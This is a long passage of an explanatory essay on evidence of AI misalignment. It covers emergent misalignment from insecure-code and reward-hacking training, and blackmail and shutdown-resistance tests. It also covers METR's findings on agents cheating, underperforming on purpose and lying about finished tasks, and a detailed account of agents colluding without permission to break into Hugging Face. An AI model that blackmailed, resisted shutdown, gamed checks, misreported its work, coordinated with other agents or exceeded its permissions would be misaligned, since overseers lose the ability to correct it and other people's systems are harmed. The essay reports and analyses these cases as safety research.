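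Mixing good examples with bad ones had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a template asked for Python formatting. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

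A model like this could pass its developers' tests without trying to deceive anyone, as a schemer would, because none of the questions mentioned fish. Features could help detect the problem. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which their tests found no misaligned answers.

### When a model learns to cheat

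In all these experiments, researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a study in November 2025 that started instead from reward hacking, which developers try to avoid. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments where cheating earned rewards.

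After the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad if you teach it to*, the model pretended to share its developers' aims, disrupted monitoring, framed colleagues, cooperated with hackers and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers had it help write code for their study, it built a weaker tool for detecting misalignment.

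This goes beyond hostile words, although the colleagues and hackers were part of staged scenarios. The model also didn't always act on its reasoning. In one scenario, it was a customer service agent, and a hacking group offered to free it from its restrictions in exchange for secret access to the system. The model considered that refusing might mean missing a chance to escape its safety constraints, but it refused because it judged the risk of being caught too high. Its refusal therefore gives little reason to expect the same choice when nobody is watching.

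Further training on people's ratings only partly fixed the problem. The model behaved well in conversation and stayed misaligned when it was programming.

Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed was much simpler and worked better. The researchers used instructions such as "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Strict warnings against cheating made the wider misbehaviour worse, because the model then learned to do something it had been told was wrong. Anthropic says it already uses the permissive instructions, known as inoculation prompts, when it trains Claude.

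Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. One of the misalignment tests put the model in charge of trading at an investment firm, where it could fabricate evidence against a human manager to expand its own role. With permission to cheat, the models scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. But Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from permission.

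Instructions that permit bad behavior during training may also have lasting effects. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained with such instructions passed the standard tests but could turn hostile when a prompt used similar wording, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training was closer to the kind Anthropic uses.

Learning to cheat doesn't always have such broad effects. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more likely to invent answers to questions that required tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Anthropic's hints may partly explain the stronger result in its study, since they led the model to cheat more blatantly than it might have without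 them.

Emergent misalignment has also appeared in reward models, the programs that score other models' answers during training. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models are more vulnerable to it than the corresponding language models. A misaligned reward model could pass bad behaviour on to every model it helps to train.

### Motives that come from characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, offers an explanation of why permission makes such a difference even though the model cheats either way. On this account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. Each training example then works as evidence about who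 the Assistant is. Similarly, a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model initially gives a weight of 98% to a conscientious Assistant, 1.5% to a careless one and 0.5% to a malicious one. They would put a security flaw into their code 1%, 20% and 80% of the time. If training shows the Assistant writing flawed code, we multiply each weight by the matching probability:

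| Character | Starting weight | Chance of a flaw | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 98% | 1% | 0.0098 | 58% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 20% | 0.0030 | 18% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 80% | 0.0040 | 24% |

After a second flawed answer, the malicious character's weight is about 82%. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters would probably have supplied it, so the weights would hardly have changed.

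This calculation explains the direction of the change better than its size. By the calculation, the malicious character would be nearly certain after 6,000 examples, but the insecure code model gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time, even on the selected questions.

Marks and colleagues give evidence that doesn't involve hostility. Fine-tuning a model to use old-fashioned names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the 19th century. In another test, researchers began a thought for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by writing that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded such a goal. The model had probably picked it up from writing about AI takeover, where paperclips are the standard example.

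If this account is right, an AI's dangerous motives should be ones that humans would recognize. Marks and colleagues expect traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Such motives would be somewhat easier to predict, but the insecure code experiment shows how hard it is to tell in advance which character a set of examples will bring out.

The account may also be incomplete, because Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. They contrast two extreme views, one in which the language model only simulates the Assistant and has no aims of its own, and another in which it has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. If the second view is correct, making the Assistant kind won't make the system safe.

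Other researchers doubt that personas explain emergent misalignment at all. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether persona explanations generalize, because they depend heavily on particular training datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two rival accounts without personas. According to one, fine-tuning makes a model follow instructions more closely and interpret them as having hostile intent. The steering experiments are a good reason to prefer the persona account for the models tested, but they don't rule out a different cause in other models.

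### Amodei's alternative to simple power-seeking

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the idea of personas to argue against both sides of the debate about motives. One side is the view, which he attributes to LeCun, that an AI can't go rogue because such an impulse has nowhere to come from. He replies that AI systems have already shown obsessions, deception, blackmail and cheating, although their developers wanted none of these.

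Amodei also criticizes the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. On this view, a model trains on many tasks, learns that power helps with nearly all of them, and applies that lesson in the real world. Amodei thinks people who find this conclusive have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas real models inherit many humanlike motivations from their training text. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so that it doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone.

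This is a good objection to the word "inevitably". It does less damage to the more limited argument from instrumental convergence, which applies only to systems with certain goals. Amodei himself accepts a more moderate worry. Models develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and some of it will be both persistent and destructive. He gives several examples of how that might happen:

- A model reads science fiction in which AIs rebel, and comes to expect the same of itself.
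- It takes a moral idea to an extreme, and decides that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals or have driven species to extinction.
- It concludes that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat all the other players.
- It develops a personality that we would call paranoid, violent or unstable in a human.
- It has a power-hungry character and enjoys being an evil mastermind, whatever the power is for.

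Some evidence supports the first of these. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* reports that Anthropic has blamed some of its models' misbehaviour mainly on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The others are speculation, and Amodei doesn't claim any one of them is likely. He worries about them as a group because developers can't reliably control the process that produces them.

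Amodei describes the cheating study in similar terms, saying that Claude "decided it must be a 'bad person'" after it cheated. This is a natural reading if models work by simulating characters, but in a footnote he calls that idea a hypothesis that Anthropic is still testing. The experiment itself shows only that the model's behaviour changed with the instructions.

A destructive persona would also have to last long enough to carry out a takeover. Evans said the insecure code models were "not coherent", because the same question could get a nice answer or a malicious one. Amodei expects persistence to increase because companies are training models to complete longer tasks.

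### Whether good behaviour spreads too

Training a model on a few good examples might also bring out a good character. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a test of this idea. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on good responses in just two areas of safety, harassment and illegal activity. The model became safer across a broad range of areas, including some that the researchers had removed from the training data. This worked with each of four sets of principles, three based on traditional ethical theories and one on the idea that AI should serve humanity.

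Developers could also begin earlier, in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. Adding documents about AI behaving well reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about AI behaving badly raised it. Later training weakened these effects without removing them. Marks and colleagues recommend giving AI systems better role models than the Terminator, and Anthropic has since trained Claude on stories about AIs that behave ethically.

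Jose and Stastny's results are a reason not to rely on this too much. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and trained Llama on them before it learned to cheat. The model seemed to accept this view, defending it in debates and approving of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its training runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

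By contrast, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers eliminated the effect using similar documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that documents can teach a model a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. Whatever the reason, a model's stated beliefs did not reliably predict how further training would change it.

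For now, the dramatic cases come mostly from laboratories. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI* said in January 2026 that this was "mostly not happening to public AI models". Companies can choose their training examples carefully and test the resulting models. But Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's lab, told Quanta Magazine that anyone who can keep training a model after its release can undo much of that work. Retraining is easy enough that a developer can restore a model's good character with 120 examples, and someone else can use the same process to replace it.

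## What motives AI agents have shown in tests and in one real attack

The models fine-tuned on insecure code talked about enslaving humanity, but they had no tools to attempt it. Researchers test what a model does when it can act by giving it something like an email account and putting it in a fictional situation where harming someone would help it. These tests have produced the most famous stories of AI misbehaviour, and critics have found fault with many of them. Agents working on ordinary tasks now provide better evidence, and in July 2026 a large group of them attacked a real company.

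### Blackmail and shutdown tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, the model managed email for an invented firm. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace it with another system and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use this information, but it could send messages without asking permission. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. The highest rate of blackmail was 96%, according to the essay *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models that reached this rate, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed him in 80% of its runs.

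Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to stay in operation, so the percentages don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. They also depended on whether the model thought the situation was real. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it had written that the situation seemed real, and 6.5% of the time when it had written that the situation seemed to be a test.

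Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran a simpler test the same year. A model was solving a list of maths problems when a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still resisted in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused, though some people took its resistance as a sign of a survival instinct. It had been told to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, but not which took priority. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

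This result is strong evidence against the idea that o3 wanted to survive for its own sake, since an animal's fear of death doesn't vanish when someone clarifies the rules. It is less reassuring about safety because, if this explanation is right, o3 prioritised a list of maths problems over a person's ability to switch it off, and nobody can write a clarifying instruction for every such conflict in advance.

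### Whether the tests found motives or supplied them

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared this research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers in those studies were fond of their animals and read too much into a few striking moments. Summerfield and his colleagues argued that scheming research also relies too much on anecdotes, describes models in human terms too readily, and often lacks control conditions or a clear theory to test.

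Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* examined the transcripts behind some of the anecdotes. Hinton had told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning it would be replaced. He concluded that it really didn't want anyone to shut it down. Transcripts of such a test by Apollo Research, which checks AI systems for deception, show that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. They then planted an email that said the company was replacing the chatbot because the company no longer shared that goal, and that made clear how the chatbot could copy itself.

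Hinton told the magazine that his story came from a passage in Anthropic's published description of Claude 4. He defended his conclusion by citing instrumental convergence, arguing that an agent has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied with much the same coffee example as Crawford, pointing out that people don't behave this way.

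The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raised a more basic objection. He thinks a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a body, which falls apart unless the system keeps maintaining it. Such a system would put staying alive before any task, and might refuse work because it was overheating. A language model isn't like this, because nothing it writes affects whether it continues to exist.

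As Quanta Magazine points out, the researchers supplied the goal, which was renewable energy. The chatbot, given a heavy hint, copied itself as a means to that goal. Hinton's argument predicts this behavior, and it doesn't require the chatbot to care about existing in Di Paolo's sense. The test doesn't show whether a model would do the same under normal instructions, since hardly any employer tells an assistant that nothing else matters. Mitchell herself doesn't find the distinction between real and pretended motives very reassuring. She warned that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

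### Why Claude resorted to blackmail, and how far training helped

Anthropic's researchers later partly agreed with the critics. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the blackmail: training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded something like it, training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. The researchers now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When it had tools and faced a dilemma, it treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would.

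In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had some other name than when it was called Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to the Claude character, which the model could stop playing.

The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour. In three staged situations where Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Even training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also discussed its values and its reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

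A very different set of examples worked equally well with about 1/28 as much text. In these, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the AI has no decision of its own to make. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the examples worked much less well, and the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

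These are large improvements, but a low score on a test can be misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations like those in the tests, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test can hide a problem without solving it.

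A model may also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on how models work internally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become far better at recognizing tests. The models that Kutasov and colleagues retrained couldn't have read about the blackmail scenario, because their early training ended before Anthropic published it, but they could still have found it contrived.

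Other results are less encouraging about how well good training carries over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to build on experiments by Tice and colleagues, who had improved small models with documents about well-behaved AIs. In OpenAI's model, documents about good AIs and documents about bad ones led to similar scores on realistic tests of conversation and agent work. In a December update for Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warned more broadly that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carry over better than others, but nobody can yet predict how far a given method will carry over.

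Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. So researchers can now study how agents misbehave in real incidents as well as in tests set at invented companies.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, looked for motives in agents' everyday work. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR's resulting report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

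METR applied these categories to one crime, a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They didn't have the means to keep it going against a serious effort to find it and shut it down.

The motive METR had in mind was rather mundane. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that agents often have a limited allowance of computing power, so obtaining more could help them finish tasks and earn the approval that training rewards. In one very small case of gathering resources as a means to an end, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use a particular older model, but the account it had been given was out of credit. Claude noted that the scoring depended only on results, and went online to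 find a free model to use instead.

Agents often cheated when tasks were hard. On a difficult version of one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Another agent, assigned to make a program run faster, tampered with the timer. A third obtained the answers to its test, then made its own answer worse because a perfect score might have looked suspicious.

Companies report much lower rates, mainly because models cheat far less on tasks they can do. But newer models aren't always more honest when they can't do the task. GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task 29% of the time, compared with 7% for the model before it. On METR's hardest tasks, 16% of the runs that appeared successful involved cheating, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter post that calls for more outside scrutiny of AI companies.

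Takeover would require a more ambitious motive than getting a better score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour when it assessed motives, so this finding doesn't depend on the tests that Summerfield and his colleagues criticized.

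This is only partly reassuring. METR saw more than any outsider had before, and it would have had every reason to report a power grab if it had found one. But it relied on the companies for much of its information. They could remove details, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies, although it stands by its conclusions. And agents too weak to sustain a rogue deployment had little to gain from attempting a bigger one, so an agent that wanted long-term power and understood its own limits would have behaved well in early 2026 too.

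### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account the following month in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study what the agents had written while they worked. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, tried to establish why the agents had broken in.

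The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each task specifies a weakness in a piece of software, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Many of the tasks (30–40%, by the test creators' estimate) were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness offered no way to reach the flag.

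Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have.

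The difficulty of the tasks seems to have had a lot to do with it. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The comparison with agents given easier tasks suggests that the trouble began with agents that couldn't finish and wouldn't give up. If the agents had simply been eager to escape or attack someone, those with easier tasks should have been too. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, since an agent that solves its task stops and has less time to get into trouble.

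### What the agents wanted

The investigators had AI models read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and label every reason that each agent gave. Most agents gave several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
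| To obtain credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
| To look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. The listed motives don't include hurting people or gaining lasting power. But two-thirds of the agents were interested in credentials and resources, which are useful for almost any purpose. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks altogether and pursued access and information because these might help the group. Instrumental convergence roughly predicts this behavior, although the final goal was only to pass a test.

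The agents' interest in the scoring was based on a mistake. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag and reject any they had obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI hadn't included this check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to fool a check that didn't exist, and attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues there.

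Someone who knew that the agents wanted a high score, and knew exactly how OpenAI awarded it, would have seen no reason for an attack. To predict the attack, they would have needed to know what the agents falsely believed.

The agents also knew throughout that they were taking a test. Claude behaved better in the blackmail scenario when it thought it was being tested, but these agents' attention to the test made them behave worse, because they were trying to satisfy an imagined examiner and treated a real company as a source of hints.

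### What they knew was wrong

Many of the agents recognized that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. The investigators looked for agents that mistakenly thought the attack was part of the task and found none. One agent gave its reasons for continuing: "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Approval from another agent could be enough to overcome an agent's objection. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and went ahead, although the other agent had no more right to authorize the attack than the first did. Over 90% of the 533 agents in contact with the group during the attack took part.

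A few agents refused some or all of the activity. Wijk and colleagues found one that judged it malicious and took no part. OpenAI quotes agents that looked at what the others were doing, called it unethical and withdrew. Another agent kept using access it shouldn't have had, but decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks.

In the strangest case, an agent in a group that was breaking into a company wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and politely ask for access. It worried that this might count as manipulating a real person, so it asked the group for consent. Another agent in the group vetoed the email for that reason, and the first agent obeyed.

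The agents had evidently learned a good deal about right and wrong in training, including some fairly fine distinctions. This supports Thorstad's point that AI systems reproduce many human moral judgments. But the investigators found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did, which shows that such judgments can have little effect when they compete with a task.

None of the agents told a human. The investigators searched all their records for agents that considered it and found between three and six. Some of these decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. But the agents don't seem to have been very concerned about hiding from people. They put great effort into deceiving the scoring program and often thought about automated security checks that were in their way, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that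 they wanted to avoid human detection.

### Helping one another

The agents' willingness to help one another is the hardest part of their behavior to explain as simple score-seeking. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and agents nearing the end of their runs passed on their notes. The agents didn't seem to leave the work to others.

Some agents went further and ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances or end their runs. One agent with a very large allowance of work left hesitated, because stopping early would give up its chance to pass. But it expected the scoring program to disqualify it anyway, so it decided that its chance was probably close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another noted a gut feeling that it shouldn't throw away its remaining time, but ran the experiment because fairness and the benefit to the others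 seemed to require it.

An agent with an instinct for survival would be harder to persuade. The first agent's reasoning fits Omohundro's argument better, at least in part. If staying in operation is valuable only as a means to a high score, it loses its value once the score is out of reach. That explains why the agent was willing to stop, but not why it cared whether the other agents passed.

OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorized communication grew out of that training. If so, the agents had learned to cooperate with any agent they met, when their developers wanted them to cooperate only with their assigned teammates. This would be goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun. The cheating has a more direct explanation. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating,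 which became more frequent as the run went on.

Neither habit sounds especially dangerous on its own. Helpful agents that didn't cheat would have had no reason to target Hugging Face, and a cheating agent working alone would have achieved much less. The investigators think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

### How much the investigators could establish

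Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had only six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could read only a small part themselves, so they relied on AI models to do most of the reading. They also didn't have time for a detailed check of the labels behind the table of motives.

GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. The investigators didn't catch it lying but aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. They also couldn't question the research model that was mainly responsible for the attack.

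OpenAI could remove confidential information, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues also say they were aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

Another limit is that the table includes only the motives the agents wrote down. A model's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its behaviour, and reading more of it wouldn't solve that problem. These agents wrote openly about cheating and breaking rules, which makes it less likely that they were concealing a worse motive, but doesn't rule it out.

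### Whether the agents went rogue

Commentators disagreed about what to call the incident. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, an expert named Buckley compared the agents to a dog told to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park down the road, the dog will go there, and the owner has underestimated how literally it would take the command. Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI safety company Conscium, added that only humans have intent, and that people train models with goals in mind.

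Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues instead that people who describe the incident as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point. It accepts that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and that AI systems have been finding odd ways to cheat on tests for years.

Buckley is right that the agents had no grudge against Hugging Face and no grand plan. But the comparison with the dog fails because the agents knew that what they were doing was off limits and did it anyway, which a dog doesn't do. Hulme's remark doesn't help much either, because OpenAI's staff intended the agents to use one specified weakness in one piece of software, and the agents understood this and did something else.

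The setting greatly affected the model's behaviour. OpenAI later measured how often a model would try to break into infrastructure while taking the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. This is good news for ChatGPT's users, but it also means that a model's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. A developer who tested only the product would have seen very little of the problem.

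The incident undermines the claim that an AI won't do serious harm unless someone builds in a drive to do it. Nobody was injured, but the harm to computer systems and private data was serious enough for OpenAI to put its largest planned training run on hold. To cause it, the agents needed only a task they couldn't complete, a habit of cheating and some encouragement from others. They gave other people's interests some weight, but usually not enough to change what they did.

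The attack is much weaker evidence for a takeover. As far as anyone can tell, the agents had no aims beyond passing the test. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one the world will get. That is a personal judgment about where AI is heading, and the records can't confirm it. The investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have been willing to cause more severe harm, such as hurting someone, to pass the test.

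## How a system that only produces text could do physical harm

The agents that attacked Hugging Face produced only text. Software carried out the commands they wrote, and that was enough to break into the company's systems. But the attack injured nobody, so a sceptic can accept this account and still doubt that text could kill people.

Noah Smith's March 2023 essay on his blog, Noahpinion, subtitled "It's just a chatbot, dude," makes the best-developed case for doubting that a chatbot could do physical harm. Smith has since changed his mind about much of it.

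### Smith's argument in 2023

Smith compares a chatbot to the old gag with a fake hand in a sleeve. People who see the hand assume there is an arm behind it, and people who have a good conversation with a program assume it has the rest of human intelligence too. His argument that language models won't destroy humanity runs roughly like this:

1. A language model talks, and that is all it does.
2. It talks only when a person prompts it. If someone left it running, it would just produce more text.
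3. Weapons and robots don't take orders in ordinary language, and it would be silly to build them that way.
4. So a language model could harm people only through other people, by teaching them to do harm or by talking them into it.
5. As a teacher it adds little, because it learned whatever it knows about weapons from sources that a search engine can also find.
6. As a persuader it adds little, because cults, drugs and despots already talk people into terrible things.
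7. So there is no plausible way for a language model to end humanity.

For the third step, Smith imagines the officer with the launch codes asking Microsoft's chatbot, Bing, whether to fire the missiles. He thinks any AI that controlled nuclear weapons would be a program that worked with numbers, so better chatbots wouldn't add to the danger.

He also considers a story in which AI systems steal millions from a bank, order biological material from a laboratory while posing as researchers, and pay someone to release the result. He replies that language models can't use a banking system "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do". Developers have since built and trained them to use computers in general, which covers most of what a person can do on one.

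Smith was also calm because he thought a rogue chatbot would have to make the destruction of humanity one of its very first bad acts, since anything smaller would put people on their guard. He still believes something like this. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he said that incidents of AI agents going rogue make him less worried, because institutions rarely act on a danger until a small version of it happens. He gave the example of explosive fertilizer, which Americans could buy in large amounts without attracting attention until Timothy McVeigh's bombing. The Hugging Face attack was a warning of this kind, and OpenAI did put a training run on hold. Whether such warnings are enough depends on how much more capable the next rogue system is than the last.

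One commenter on the 2023 essay objected that people in AI safety were worried about where the technology was heading, and that hardly any of them had said the chatbots of the day could wipe people out. That seems right, and Smith was also right about those chatbots. Even Dario Amodei, who is far more worried than Smith, wrote in September 2026 that the models of 2023 couldn't act as agents "in any coherent way".

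### What Smith kept and what he gave up

In early 2026 Smith revisited the essay in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, also on Noahpinion. He still thinks it would have been correct if he had written "chatbots" instead of "language models". A chatbot is only an interface for typing and reading text, and the model behind it can do other things.

He had missed that computer code is also a language. A model can learn code the same way it learns English, and code is easier in one respect, because a computer can check whether a program works. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that models could barely program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI companies.

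A model that only produces text can do physical harm if people connect its output to machines, because text can include code that machines act on. If a model writes "stop pump 4" in a chat window, someone reads it and the pump keeps running, but if software passes an equivalent command to the computer that runs a waterworks, the pump stops.

The second step of the argument fails for a related reason. A person has to start an agent, but it can then work for hours or days without further instructions.

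Smith told Shapira that he now puts the risk of civilization collapsing or humanity dying out at about 10%, roughly ten times his earlier figure. The number deserves little weight, because he got it partly by pressing several AI models until their estimates rose from about 1.5% to 10%, and he couldn't push them much higher. His reasons are more useful than the number. He thinks only an engineered virus or an army of robots could physically destroy humanity, and that AI agents have made the virus much easier to imagine.

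### Software that runs machines

Power stations, trains and water pumps take instructions from computers. Anyone who can send commands to those computers, or change their programs, can control the machines without needing a body or having to persuade anybody. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by interfering with the computers that controlled them.

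Human experts wrote Stuxnet, so it doesn't show how much of such an attack an AI agent could carry out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and groups linked to governments were already using AI in attacks, though mostly to make familiar kinds of attack faster or larger. Since then, the Hugging Face agents have broken into a company without anyone directing them to.

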